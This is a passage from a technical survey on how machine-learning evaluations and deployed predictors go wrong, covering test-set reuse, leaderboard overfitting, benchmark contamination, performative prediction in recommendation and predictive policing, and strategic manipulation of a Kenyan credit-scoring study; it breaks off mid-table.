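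The contest on recognising spoken words had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public examples. The formula √(*k*/*n*) gives a value well above 1 here, so it allows any amount of overfitting. Yet the best submissions scored slightly better on the private data than on the public data. The submissions came from many teams, however, and no one team could combine all the scores as the random-label attack does. Overfitting of this kind was usually small, but in a contest on insurance purchases, public scores overstated the private scores of the best submissions by about one point.

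### Why reuse did so little damage

One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that researchers who take notice of a new model only when it clearly beats the previous best behave much like the Ladder. They ignore most small differences in scores, so they learn little about the test set's quirks.

Mania and colleagues point to the similarity of the models. They compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs, and on average both models in a pair were right, or both wrong, on 85% of the images. Models with the same accuracies but independent errors would have agreed on 62%. If two models make almost the same mistakes, a test set that overstates the accuracy of one also overstates the accuracy of the other, so testing both adds little risk of a misleading score. By the usual bound, 50,000 images are enough to test about 257,000 models fixed in advance, with every score within one percentage point of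 the model's true accuracy. Taking similarity into account raises the number of models about fourfold.

Test sets with more classes are also harder to overfit. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that with *m* classes the worst-case gain falls to about √(*k*/(*nm*)), for moderate *k* and ignoring logarithms. A random guess among 1,000 classes is nearly always wrong, so its score gives little information about the correct answers. Their best attack on ImageNet used a good model's predictions to narrow down the likely classes and gained about 3 points from 5,000 queries. The random-label attack would gain about 7 points on a two-class test set of the same size.

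These explanations are compatible, and Mania and colleagues expect the full answer to combine them. None of them protects a test set from a developer who behaves differently. The many-classes result doesn't apply to yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a patient will be admitted.

### Leaderboards with many scores

Language-model benchmarks often publish a separate score for each task, and users weigh the tasks differently. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that this undermines the protection the Ladder offers. Suppose three models have error rates on two tasks of 10% and 90%, 40% and 40%, and 90% and 10%. Each model is the best for some users, so a leaderboard that serves all of them has to reveal information about all three. The number of models that can each become the best for some user grows exponentially with the number of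 tasks.

They calculate how large a test set must be to keep the best scores accurate. With a fixed number of criteria, the size has to grow only as log *k*. Once the number of criteria exceeds some constant times log *k*, the size has to grow as √*k*, the same rate as for arbitrary questions that depend on earlier answers. When *k* is 1,000, log *k* is about 7, and some real benchmarks have ten tasks. Without a value for the constant, we can't tell from the theorem whether ten criteria are enough to require the faster growth.

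Allouah and Duchi also attacked saved results from four real benchmarks. They took two language models with complementary weaknesses and created thousands of random "routers", which send each question to one model or the other. As in the random-label attack, they then used a majority vote to combine the routers that looked promising on the leaderboard. They called the result a false winner if it ranked first on the reused questions but not on questions they held back.

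When the leaderboard showed only new records on one overall score, 48.5% of trials produced a false winner. When it showed the task scores of every router that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on all tasks, 95.2% did. On one benchmark, HELM Lite, the rates were 0.8% and 99.2%. None of the combined routers ranked first on the held-back questions. These were deliberate attacks, most with 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem. But the results mean that ImageNet's good record may not extend to leaderboards with many scores, because researchers mostly judged ImageNet models on one score.

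### Equal and unequal access to the test

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) provides more reassuring evidence. Hyperparameters are settings that a developer chooses before training, such as how fast the model learns. Textbooks advise choosing them on separate validation data, but published code for several well-known models chooses them on the same data it uses to report results. The researchers trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks, trying 30 random settings in each run, and compared choosing the best setting on validation data with choosing it on the test set.

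Tuning models on the test set raised average accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on a small language task. In 35 of 40 cases, the increase was smaller than the normal variation between runs. When developers tuned every model this way, the same model came first on all five benchmarks, and only two pairs of near-equal models swapped places. But when only one model at a time had this advantage, 18 of the 40 models overtook a rival they would otherwise have trailed.

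The experiment covers only the milder kind of reuse, because the researchers drew the 30 settings at random without looking at earlier scores. The models were therefore effectively fixed in advance, and the log *k* bound applies. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who studies each result before choosing the next setting could overfit more. Ordinary tuning can cause harmful over-adaptation even with separate validation data, but *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports no sign of this in about 60% of the tuning runs it examined.

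Developers do not have equal access to Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a handful of companies could test several versions of a model privately and withdraw scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores varied independently, the best score would be about two standard errors too high on average, while a competitor's single submission would have no such bias.

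Some companies also received far more of the Arena's data than others. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%. In their experiments, even limited extra data produced relative gains of up to 112% on ArenaHard, a test set drawn from the same kind of prompts. Such gains need not be luck, because a model can become better at pleasing Arena voters without becoming better at other work. New votes from the same people would not reveal the difference. The leaderboard would need to limit private tests and publish every score to remove the selection advantage, and developers would need evidence from other users to find out whether the gains carry over.

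### Leaked and faulty test items

A benchmark can also mislead even when nobody has tuned a model to its scores. If test questions and their answers enter the training data, a model can recall the answers, so even its first score is inflated. If the marking is wrong, a correct answer can lose points even if the developer has carefully avoided the test set. These faults need different remedies than adaptive overfitting does.

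| Fault | How it distorts scores | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive overfitting | Developers keep changes that happen to suit the test examples | Less detailed feedback, or new examples from the same source |
| Leakage into training data | The model recalls answers instead of working them out | New items that the model cannot have seen |
| Faulty items | The marking rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones | Checking and repairing the items |

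The Ladder and Thresholdout address only adaptive overfitting. They limit what developers learn from scores, so they cannot help when the answers are already in the training data. A larger test set does not help with faulty items if the new items have the same faults.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, became a standard test of coding ability after OpenAI released it in 2024. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and automatic tests then check whether the change works. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

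The two faults make each other worse. The tests accept the fix that the project's own programmers wrote, so a model that has memorized that fix will pass even when the tests are too narrow, while a model that produces a different correct solution may fail. If 10% of the tests rejected everything except the original fix, a model that hadn't been trained on the fixes would rarely score much above 90%, and a score close to 100% would suggest leakage. Leakage can also distort the ranking, because companies use different training data and some of it will contain more of the answers.

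Replacing the test items deals with leakage for a while but makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. Recht and colleagues shifted average ImageNet accuracy by about 14 points by changing only how strongly workers had to agree on an image's label. Anyone who replaces a benchmark has to run the older models on the new items too, or a harder test will look like a decline in the models.

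## Models that shape their own training data: video recommendations and police patrols

Collecting a new test set fixes the problems caused by reusing an old one, as long as the model does not affect the new examples. On a video platform, it can. Suppose the platform trains a model to predict how long a visitor will watch each video, then shows the videos with the highest predictions at the top of the page. People tend to watch what they see first, so a high prediction adds to a video's watch time. When the platform retrains the model on recent viewing, the training data include the effects of the model's earlier predictions.

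A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Predictions of watch time are partly self-fulfilling. A navigation service's prediction that a road will be clear is self-defeating, because drivers then fill the road. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast changes the economy and so invalidates the forecast. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true. Let *R*(*p*) be the outcome that follows a forecast *p*, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. Since *R*(0) is at least 0 and *R*(1) is at most 1, if *R* is continuous then some forecast *p* must satisfy *R*(*p*) = *p*, which means it matches the outcome it causes.

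### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, extended this idea to machine learning. They write θ for a model's parameters and *D*(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once somebody deploys that model. Ordinary machine learning assumes that *D* is the same for every θ. Here each retraining fits the model to data that the previous one produced:

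θ_{*t*+1} = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from *D*(θ_*t*).

A stable point is a model that this procedure leaves unchanged, because no other model would fit the data from its use better. The optimal model is the one with the lowest loss when each candidate is judged on the data its own release would produce. The two can differ. The framework assumes that the data depend only on the current model, so it leaves out viewers whose tastes change slowly over years of recommendations. Later work covers such cases.

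Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if deploying the model changes the data little enough. The condition is ε < γ/β, where ε bounds how much the data distribution shifts when the model's parameters change, γ is the strong convexity of the loss, and β is its smoothness.

- ε limits how strongly the data respond. If the parameters of two models are a distance *r* apart, the data distributions they produce are at most ε*r* apart. The researchers measure this by the average distance one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.
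- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change.
- γ is the minimum upward curvature of the loss, which must be positive.

The proof starts with two models a distance *r* apart. The data they produce are at most ε*r* apart, so at any given parameters the slopes of the two average losses differ by at most βε*r*. Because each average loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, this difference moves its lowest point by at most βε*r*/γ. Each retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, repeated retraining leads to the same model from any starting point. With a factor of one half, ten retrainings bring a model about a thousand times closer to that stable point.

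Retraining can fail to converge if any one of the theorem's assumptions doesn't hold. Perdomo and colleagues construct a case where the loss has no curvature and the model jumps between two extremes forever, no matter how weakly it affects the data. Deep networks do not meet the curvature condition, so the theorem doesn't cover most large recommendation systems.

Thresholds cause another kind of failure. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, discuss an example in which the outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most one half and 0 if it is higher. Suppose 1 means a jammed road and 0 a clear one. A traffic service predicts 0, so everyone takes the road and it jams. The service retrains and predicts 1, so everyone avoids the road and it clears. The predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. No stable point exists, because the outcome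 jumps from 1 to 0 at the threshold and no prediction equals the outcome it produces.

Such jumps are common, because institutions often act when a prediction crosses a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo cite schools in Wisconsin that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. Students just below it are much more likely to graduate than students just above it.

Farina and Perdomo propose choosing at random among several models. One way to produce suitable models is to retrain on all the data so far, instead of only the latest. In the road example, the predictions then run 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on towards 0.5. They prove that a random choice from such a series becomes stable as the series grows, meaning that no single fixed model would do noticeably better on the data the series produces. Their proof makes no assumption about how people respond.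 But stability does not make the predictions accurate. The road is always either clear or jammed, so a prediction near 0.5 is always wrong by about a half.

### Can retraining find what viewers like?

The condition ε < γ/β treats the model's influence as small. On a platform that controls what people see, it may be the largest influence on what they watch. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies this case with a simple rule for watch time, in which a video's average is *a* × quality + *b* × current prediction. Quality stands for whatever makes people watch the video regardless of the prediction, and *b* is the strength of the feedback. Retraining then gives

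next prediction = (*a* × quality + *b* × current prediction) / (1 + *d*),

where *d* is a penalty on large predictions that the developer can choose. Developers normally use such penalties to prevent overfitting, but here the penalty limits the feedback.

For a video of quality 10, with *a* = 0.2, *b* = 0.6, no penalty and a starting prediction of 0, the next predictions are 2, 3.2 and 3.92. They converge to 5, which is stable because 0.2 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 5. If *b* is 1.2 instead, the predictions are 2, 4.4 and 7.28, and they grow without limit. Adding a penalty of *d* = 0.5 makes them converge to about 6.7. In general, the predictions converge if the absolute value of *b* is less than 1 + *d*.

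Hardt's main claim is about how videos are ranked, so the example needs a second video. This one has a quality of 5 but starts with a prediction of 8, which is too high. Each cell of the table gives the prediction for the better video, then the worse one.

| Setting | Start | After 1 retraining | After 3 | After 6 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b* = 0.6, *d* = 0 | 0 / 8 | 2.0 / 5.8 | 3.9 / 3.7 | 4.8 / 2.8 | 5.0 / 2.5 |
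| *b* = 1.2, *d* = 0 | 0 / 8 | 2.0 / 10.6 | 7.3 / 17.5 | 19.9 / 33.8 | no limit |
| *b* = 1.2, *d* = 0.5 | 0 / 8 | 1.3 / 7.1 | 3.3 / 5.7 | 4.9 / 4.6 | 6.7 / 3.3 |

In the first and third rows, the better video overtakes the worse one and ends with a prediction twice as high, in line with their qualities. In the second row, the worse video keeps its head start permanently. So with a large enough penalty, retraining recovers the ranking by quality even when feedback is stronger than quality. Hardt gives the example of clicks that depend 90% on a platform's display ranking and 10% on the item's quality. Repeated retraining still settles on quality, but slowly. With a feedback coefficient of 0.9 and no penalty, each retraining removes a tenth of the remaining error, so it takes 22 retrainings to remove 90% of the initial error.

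Retraining recovers the correct order of the videos but not their watch times. With the penalty, the platform predicts 6.7 minutes for the better video, while people watch it for 0.2 × 10 + 1.2 × 6.7 = 10 minutes. This error is harmless if the platform only ranks videos, but a hospital bed manager who added up forecasts like these would underestimate the total by a third.

A developer who doesn't know *b* can estimate it from two consecutive changes in a prediction. In the first example, the prediction rises by 1.2 and then by 0.72, so *b* = 0.72/1.2 = 0.6. The part due to quality is then 3.2 − 0.6 × 2 = 2. This works only if quality and feedback stay constant between retrainings. Otherwise the developer can't tell feedback from a change in taste. If only the ranking matters, the developer can instead rescale the predictions to a fixed overall size after each retraining. Hardt proves that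 this finds the right ranking however strong the positive feedback is, unless the first model ranks everything in exactly the opposite order.

These are theorems about an assumed response, and Hardt does not test them on a platform. The ranking result depends most on the assumption that feedback is equally strong for every video. Suppose a video of quality 10 gains little from prominence (*b* = 0.2), while one of quality 8 has a striking thumbnail and gains a lot (*b* = 0.6). With *a* = 0.2 and no penalty, the predictions for them settle at 2.5 and 4.0, so the worse video ranks first. Hardt proves that retraining still converges when feedback varies in this way, but not to the order of quality.

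Every video must also keep appearing in the data. The model may change how often people see a video by any amount, but if nobody sees it, retraining has no evidence to correct its prediction. Most of the results also assume unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit each video separately. "Quality" here means only the part of watch time that doesn't depend on the model, so a misleading title that attracts viewers wherever the video appears would count as quality.

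### Why data collected after release can mislead

At a stable point, a holdout set drawn from current traffic shows that no other model fits that traffic better. Another model might still do better if the platform released it, as an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues' biased coin example shows.

In a simple example, a platform has equal numbers of comedy and news videos, and a model predicts whether a visitor will finish each one. The model has one parameter, θ, and predicts a chance of 0.5 + θ for comedy and 0.5 − θ for news. Because the platform promotes videos with higher predicted chances, the true chance also depends on θ. It is 0.65 + 0.25θ for comedy and 0.35 − 0.25θ for news. Retraining leads to θ = 0.2, where the model correctly predicts that visitors will finish 70% of comedy videos. Average squared error can be used to compare this model with an alternative, θ = 0.3.

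| Model | Error on a holdout set from current traffic | Error after its own release |
|---|---|---|
| Current, θ = 0.2 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Alternative, θ = 0.3 | 0.220 | 0.205 |

The alternative does worse on the holdout set, although it would do better in use. A larger holdout set would only give a more precise estimate of 0.220, the alternative's error on data that would no longer exist after its release. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner conclude that a developer cannot, in general, use the data available under one model to determine how any other model would perform once deployed. They compare stable points to echo chambers because the data never contradict the model.

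Regular retraining would also undo the improvement. If the platform released the alternative, visitors would finish 72.5% of comedy videos instead of the predicted 80%. The next retraining would therefore lower θ to 0.225, the one after that would lower it to 0.206, and later ones would bring it back to 0.2.

The alternative has lower error because it pushes comedy harder, which makes viewers more predictable, not because it models their tastes better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering and distinguish it from learning, which means fitting the current data well. In the example, the alternative is 0.010 worse at learning but gains 0.015 from steering. The optimal model therefore has the lowest error by the platform's measure but may not be the best one for its visitors.

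A live test can reveal the difference if each visitor's behaviour depends only on the model that serves that visitor. If visitors also influence one another, for example through view counts, a small trial will miss part of the effect of a full release. The developer also has to think of trying the alternative. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that checking whether a model is stable requires only data from that model's use, while checking whether it is optimal requires comparing it with every other model, each on the data from its own use.

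When feedback is weak, a stable model performs almost as well as the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two models are at most 2*L*ε/γ apart, where *L* limits how much the loss can change as the data change. A holdout set does not reveal ε, the strength of the feedback. To estimate it, a developer has to release at least two different models and compare the data that follow each release.

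### Language models trained on generated text

Developers of language models face a similar loop when text from earlier models enters the training data. Hardt treats high-quality human-written text as the stable signal. Suppose a share λ of each new training set comes from the latest model and the rest from a fixed human source. Each retraining then multiplies the gap between the model's next-word probabilities and those of the human source by λ. Even if 90% of the text is generated, the gap halves about every seven retrainings, but it stays the same if all of the text is generated.

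That last result depends on unlimited data. In a finite sample of generated text, some rare phrases will be missing by chance. The next model may then never produce them, so later models can't learn them from generated text alone. Hardt cites earlier research in which models repeatedly trained on generated text lost parts of the original distribution this way, a failure known as model collapse. The theorem shows that a steady supply of human text corrects errors in the average, but it doesn't show how much human text is needed to preserve rare phrases.

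Keeping old data slows the correction because the growing pool of old text dilutes each new batch. If developers add 10% human and 90% generated text in each round and never discard anything, the gap after *t* rounds is proportional to *t*^(−0.1), so halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

### Police patrols and the crimes they record

A video platform can record every view, whatever its model predicted, but police record many offences, such as drug use, only if an officer is there to see them. A model that directs patrols therefore influences which crimes enter its own training data.

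Place-based predictive policing forecasts where crime will occur. It is based on the theory that crime is unevenly distributed, according to the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025). The best-known product, PredPol, divides a city into boxes 500 feet across. It gives each box a constant background rate of crime and adds a temporary increase after each recorded incident, using a method borrowed from the study of earthquake aftershocks. Police receive a map of the highest-risk boxes for each shift.

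*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the process with one officer, two districts and an urn of coloured balls.

1. Fill the urn with red balls for district A and black balls for district B, in proportion to the crimes on record.
2. Each day, draw a ball at random, send the officer to that district and put the ball back.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

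The share of black balls is both the model's estimate of B's share of crime and the share of days the officer goes to B. The researchers generously assume that an officer who visits a district discovers crime at its true rate.

Suppose first that the districts have equal crime rates and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The urn is then equally likely to settle at any split from 0 to 100%, and early luck largely determines which. An officer who chose districts by tossing a coin instead of using the urn would soon find that the rates were equal.

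Now let a visit to A have a 10% chance of finding a crime and a visit to B an 11% chance. From an even start, B receives 52.4% of the new balls on average, which is its true share of crime. But this raises B's share of the patrols, so B's share of the next balls is higher still. If B has a share *s* of the urn, its expected share of new balls is

0.11*s* / (0.11*s* + 0.10(1 − *s*)),

which is always more than *s*. At *s* = 52.4%, for example, it is 54.8%. Ensign and colleagues prove that, in the limit, the officer will go only to B, although B has just a little more crime.

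With rates this close, however, the proportions approach the limit very slowly. If we ignore chance, B reaches 90% of the balls only after the number of A's balls has grown by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. In any real period of use, the starting records and early luck would matter more than the one-point difference in crime. A system that discards old records moves faster, because each new ball changes the proportions more when there are fewer balls.

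Ensign and colleagues included such forgetting when they simulated two districts of Oakland, California. They gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day, and estimated that the districts had 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. The first district should have received 56.7% of patrols, to match its share of the incidents. When the model used only the crimes that officers discovered, the first district's share of patrols rose to 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

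### A correction, and help from residents

The proposed correction is to discard records of discovered crimes in proportion to patrols. If officers go to A 90% of the time and to B 10% of the time, the department drops 90% of A's records and 10% of B's before retraining. A crime in A then enters the data with probability 0.9 × 0.1, and a crime in B with probability 0.1 × 0.9. These are equal, so the difference in patrols cancels out and only the difference in crime remains. Survey statisticians similarly give less weight to people who were more likely to be sampled.

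In simulation, the correction brought the urn to the right proportions. The researchers also applied it to the PredPol algorithm by filtering the records that went into it, without changing the software. Over 300 simulated year-long runs, the uncorrected forecasts varied widely from run to run, while the corrected ones were still noisy but varied around the true share. The method discards more data as patrols become more uneven. With equal crime rates, a 90–10 split leaves 18% of the records, and a 99–1 split leaves only 2%.

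Residents' crime reports help because they reach the police wherever the officer is. Ensign and colleagues conclude that these reports reduce the runaway effect without removing it. The remaining error can be small in their formula. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, the first Oakland district ends up with about 60% of patrols instead of 56.7%. With rates of 10% and 11%, B ends up with 53.6% instead of 52.4%.

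The correction depends on residents reporting crime at its true rate in both districts. If people in one district distrust the police and report only half as many crimes, the model will underestimate crime there even without a feedback loop. The researchers acknowledge that reporting is known to be uneven, and that their correction might not work if discovered and reported crimes do not follow the true rates.

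Reports matter because Hardt's theorem requires a signal that doesn't depend on the model, and patrols alone don't provide one. The number of crimes they discover in a district equals the number of visits times the crime rate, so a district without patrols has no discovered crimes. In the watch-time formula, *a* is then 0 and only feedback is left. Reports add a part that doesn't depend on patrols, which makes *a* positive again.

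A department could instead calculate crimes per visit, which would restore the signal as long as officers kept visiting both districts. As visits to one district stop, the data no longer meet the condition of covering the whole input range. Perdomo and colleagues' condition fails too, because it guarantees a single stable point and the urn has two, with all patrols in A or all in B. Retraining converges, but to a point where no one can detect the mistake from the data.

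### Evidence from simulations and from real police forces

In the best-known demonstration, also a simulation, Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied a real predictive policing algorithm to the Oakland police department's records of drug crime. According to the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, the algorithm would have sent officers almost exclusively to poorer neighbourhoods with mostly minority residents. The researchers never deployed it in Oakland, so the result shows only what such software would do with records of crimes that police discover themselves.

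*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated three systems using crime data from Baltimore, and its results suggest that the runaway is not inevitable. In most scenarios, the gap between how the systems treated Black and white neighbourhoods widened over time. But when the pattern of discovered and reported crime changed enough, police attention moved elsewhere, and the gap sometimes narrowed. The urn model can't show such reversals because its crime rates are fixed. The three systems also responded differently to feedback.

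*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) provides the most detailed field evidence, from an American jurisdiction with more than a million people. In November 2019 the police there changed the list of crimes that PredPol used to produce its daytime map. The software kept calculating boxes from the old list but did not send them to officers, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers had received with similar boxes that they never saw.

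Where officers received the boxes, serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, from an average of 9.3. It also fell in the surrounding area, so it had not simply moved nearby. Recorded traffic incidents rose, though the increase was only marginally significant. Jabri concludes that the direction of feedback depends on the type of crime. Patrols deter burglary and robbery, which victims usually report, but discover traffic offences that would otherwise go unrecorded.

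PredPol's inputs in this jurisdiction were mostly the kinds of crime that fell. Patrols would therefore tend to lower a box's next forecast, the opposite of the urn's behaviour. If the forecast fell far enough, patrols could leave and crime could return, much as the road in the earlier example fills and clears. One input, reports of gunshots, rose by about 0.5 per 1,000 boxes, perhaps because officers heard more shots or residents called when police were near. This increase was much smaller than the fall in serious crime.

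Jabri also found that arrests for serious violent crime fell among white people in these areas but did not fall proportionally among Black people. So the software could increase racial disparities even though patrols reduced serious crime. The study measures the effect of patrols on crime and arrests, but not how the resulting records changed forecasts over many rounds.

An experiment in Los Angeles compared officers sent to hotspots by PredPol with officers sent by human analysts. The Markup's *does predictive police technology contribute to bias* (2020) reports that minorities made up about the same share of arrests in both groups, but that police made more arrests in PredPol's hotspots. Two of the study's three authors had helped found the company. Even if the result is accurate, it doesn't rule out feedback, because analysts who plan patrols from the same police records could repeat the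 same bias. The Markup later examined 5.9 million actual PredPol predictions and found that they tracked race and income. It found no strong correlation between predictions and arrests, which is little evidence for a simple loop in which more predictions lead to more arrests.

It is also uncertain whether the forecasts were useful. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a July 2026 review by an American think tank, describes a randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, in which a model built by the police department produced no meaningful drop in property crime. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, after its police inspector general found too little data to show that the software reduced crime. In Plainfield, New Jersey, almost none of the roughly 23,600 predictions from the renamed product, Geolitica, matched a reported crime. The review also cites a survey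 of 161 studies of place-based prediction, only six of which met the strongest standard of evidence.

Stand-alone prediction products have become less common in the United States, but the R Street Institute notes that SoundThinking took over Geolitica's clients and includes prediction in a wider set of tools. In Britain, *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) cites a West Midlands Police model of knife crime as an example of a deployed system. It lists feedback among the risks of this kind of software, because arrests are a poor measure of offending. That warning is based on earlier research, including the urn model, not on measurements of feedback in the West Midlands.

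To measure the loop directly, a police force would have to record where officers actually went, which crimes they discovered and which ones residents reported. Ensign and colleagues' correction needs similar information, because it discards records based on how likely a patrol was. The department that Jabri studied did not record the locations of its patrol cars. Officers there visited the boxes when they had time between calls, so a list of boxes for each shift would not show how much officers patrolled each one.

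## People who change their behaviour to suit the rule: a field experiment in Kenya

Loan applicants have a reason to change their behaviour to influence a lender's predictions, because a better score brings them money, whereas viewers on a video platform do not choose what to watch for that purpose. Lending apps in Kenya set credit limits using data on phone use, such as how often people call and text. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites an estimate that about 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding in 2018.

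Suppose people who make more calls have repaid more often, perhaps because busy traders have steady incomes. Once applicants learn that calls raise their credit limit, some who will not repay start making more calls too. The number of calls then depends partly on a person's normal habits and partly on how able and willing they are to change those habits. It loses its value as a predictor of repayment because people change it by different amounts. If everyone added ten calls, the lender could subtract ten, but no single correction works when some people add fifty and others add none.

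The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, which is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. An earlier version of the Kenya study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), cites a case from Indonesia. After a census asked households whether they owned a flat-screen television, people under-reported ownership by 16% in a later survey to seem poorer.

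### A lender that keeps raising the bar

Suppose a lender approves anyone with a score of at least 10. Approval is worth 6 to an applicant, and each extra point takes time and phone credit worth 2. Applicants will therefore add up to three points to get approved, so anyone who starts at 7 or above can reach 10. Suppose also that 100 applicants start at each whole-number score, and that those who start at 10 or above repay while the rest default.

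Before applicants respond, the rule makes no mistakes. Afterwards, 400 people score exactly 10, and 300 of them default. The lender retrains on these results and raises the requirement to 11, but applicants who start at 8 or 9 can still reach it.

| Required score | Loans that default | Spent on points by people who default | Spent on points by people who repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 1,200 | 0 |
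| 11 | 200 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 12 | 100 | 600 | 600 |
| 13 | 0 | 0 | 1,200 |

If a default costs the lender five times what a repaid loan earns, the lender will keep raising the requirement until it reaches 13. If the two amounts are equal, the lender has no reason to go beyond 11, and 200 bad loans remain. Applicants spend 1,200 in total at every step, but the people who repay pay more of this as the requirement rises. At 13, someone who starts at 10 spends 6, the full value of the loan, to qualify for a loan they could have got without spending anything before anyone gamed the rule.

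The point at which the lender stops raising the requirement is also fragile. At a requirement of 13, nobody has a score of 10, 11 or 12, because everyone who started there has moved up. The lender's records therefore fit any requirement from 10 to 13 equally well. If the lender lowers the requirement to win customers, the cycle of applicants raising their scores and the lender raising the requirement starts again.

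A lender that knew the values 6 and 2 could have set the requirement at 13 immediately and avoided 600 defaults. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this problem as a game between a "Jury" and a "Contestant". Jury publishes a rule *f*. Contestant, who has features *x*, can change them to *x*′ at a cost *c*(*x*, *x*′) and chooses the *x*′ that gives the best result after subtracting that cost. Jury wants *f*(*x*′) to match the correct answer for the original features, *h*(*x*), as often as possible. In the lending example, *h* approves people from 10 upwards, and the best *f* approves them from 13.

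Finding the best rule is easy when there is only one score and the cost of changing it is known. Hardt and colleagues give efficient, nearly optimal methods for a class of "separable" costs, but prove that the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves it in a reasonable time for large cases. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a related hardness result for finding even a local optimum, a rule that no neighbouring rule improves on.

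This definition treats every change as gaming because Jury aims to classify people by their original features, but some changes are real improvements. An applicant who raises a score by paying off another debt may become more likely to repay, and if everyone who raised their score did it this way, the lender could leave the requirement at 10. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), another version of the Kenya study, gives the example of an exam that leads students to study. Some researchers therefore suggest using only features that cause the outcome, although this can make predictions less accurate.

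### Measuring what it costs to change a habit

To test a rule that anticipates gaming, Björkegren and colleagues worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi. They recruited 1,557 adults who owned smartphones and installed an app that recorded calls, texts, app use, battery level, location and wifi connections. They computed more than 1,000 measures of behaviour from these records. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so the app paid people according to its predictions about them. Weekly payments were similar to a typical digital loan, about $4.80.

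During the first 19 weeks, the researchers measured how easily people could change each behaviour. Each week they randomly assigned participants either a flat payment or a reward for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. A shilling was worth about one US cent. The rate also varied at random, and some participants lost money for each action. Payments for these challenges were at least 50 shillings a week and at most 1,000 (250 before October 2019), according to the study's updated appendix (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026).

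To estimate costs from the responses, the researchers assumed that changing a behaviour by Δ costs ½*c*Δ², so each additional unit of change costs more than the last. A person who receives β for each unit gains βΔ − ½*c*Δ², which is highest when Δ = β/*c*. A large response to a small payment therefore means *c* is low. The researchers estimated each person's normal behaviour from weeks without incentives, and *c* from how much behaviour changed in weeks with incentives.

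The estimated *c* was 0.035 for sending texts, 0.48 for making calls and 1.11 for receiving them. By the formula, a reward of one cent per action would lead a typical participant each week to send about 29 extra texts, make two extra calls and receive one extra call. Complex measures, such as how much someone's evening texting varied from day to day, were much harder to change than simple counts. A participant at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change behaviour as one at the 10th.

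### How the estimator discounts cheap behaviour

A standard linear model chooses a base amount α and a weight β to minimise the average of (*y* − α − β*x*)², where *y* is the correct decision and *x* is the person's behaviour before the rule existed. The strategy-robust estimator instead minimises the average of

(*y* − α − β(*x* + β/*c*))²,

where *c* varies between people. The weight appears twice because it affects both the prediction and the behaviour behind it.

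A case with one behaviour shows the effect. Let *y* equal *x*, let *x* have a variance of 1, and let each person shift by β*g*/*c*, where *g* is gaming ability, also with a variance of 1 and unrelated to *x*. The base amount α absorbs the average shift, which leaves an average squared error of

(1 − β)² + β⁴/*c*².

The first term is the loss from giving a useful behaviour too little weight. The second is the noise that arises because some people game the rule more than others, and it grows quickly as *c* falls. Ordinary retraining fits the model to the behaviour that the last version produced, so the next weight is 1/(1 + β²/*c*²).

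| Cost *c* | Strategy-robust weight | Its error | Weight under repeated retraining | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.01 | settles at 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.29 | settles at 0.68 | 0.32 |
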